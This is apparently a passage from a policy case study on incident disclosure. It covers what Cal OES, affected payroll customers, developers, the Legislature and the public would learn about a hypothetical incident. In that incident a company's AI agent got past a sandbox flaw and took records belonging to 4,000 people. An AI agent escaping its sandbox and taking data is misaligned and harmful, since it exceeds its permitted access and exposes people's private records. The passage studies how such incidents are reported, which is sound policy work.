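| Audience | Day 15 | After repair | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Everything Alder knows so far | The full cause and proof of the repair | The investigator's report |
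| The payroll company and the 4,000 people | Which records the agent took | How it got in | The investigator's report |
| Other developers | A private warning about the sandbox flaw | How to repair it | The investigator's report |
| The Legislature | A notice that names Alder | Alder's full report, with trade secrets marked | The investigator's report and each company's total |
| The public | Alder's name, the date and the number of people affected | The flaw and the postponed repair | The investigator's report, without the training method |

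Naming Alder on day 15 would do little harm to security. Alder has already stopped the agent, so there is no intruder to alert, and the payroll company has to tell its customers anyway. If a human thief were still inside Alder's network, Cal OES would have a good reason to wait.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the part about the postponed repair. It reveals no trade secret, and attackers could not use it once Alder had fixed its monitoring. But Alder would badly want to leave it out, especially if it expected the report to be published on day 60. Keeping that part secret forever might make Alder's report franker, but then only Cal OES could notice if Alder left it out anyway. If the report were published on day 60, the engineer who had asked for the repair in January could check whether it mentioned her request.
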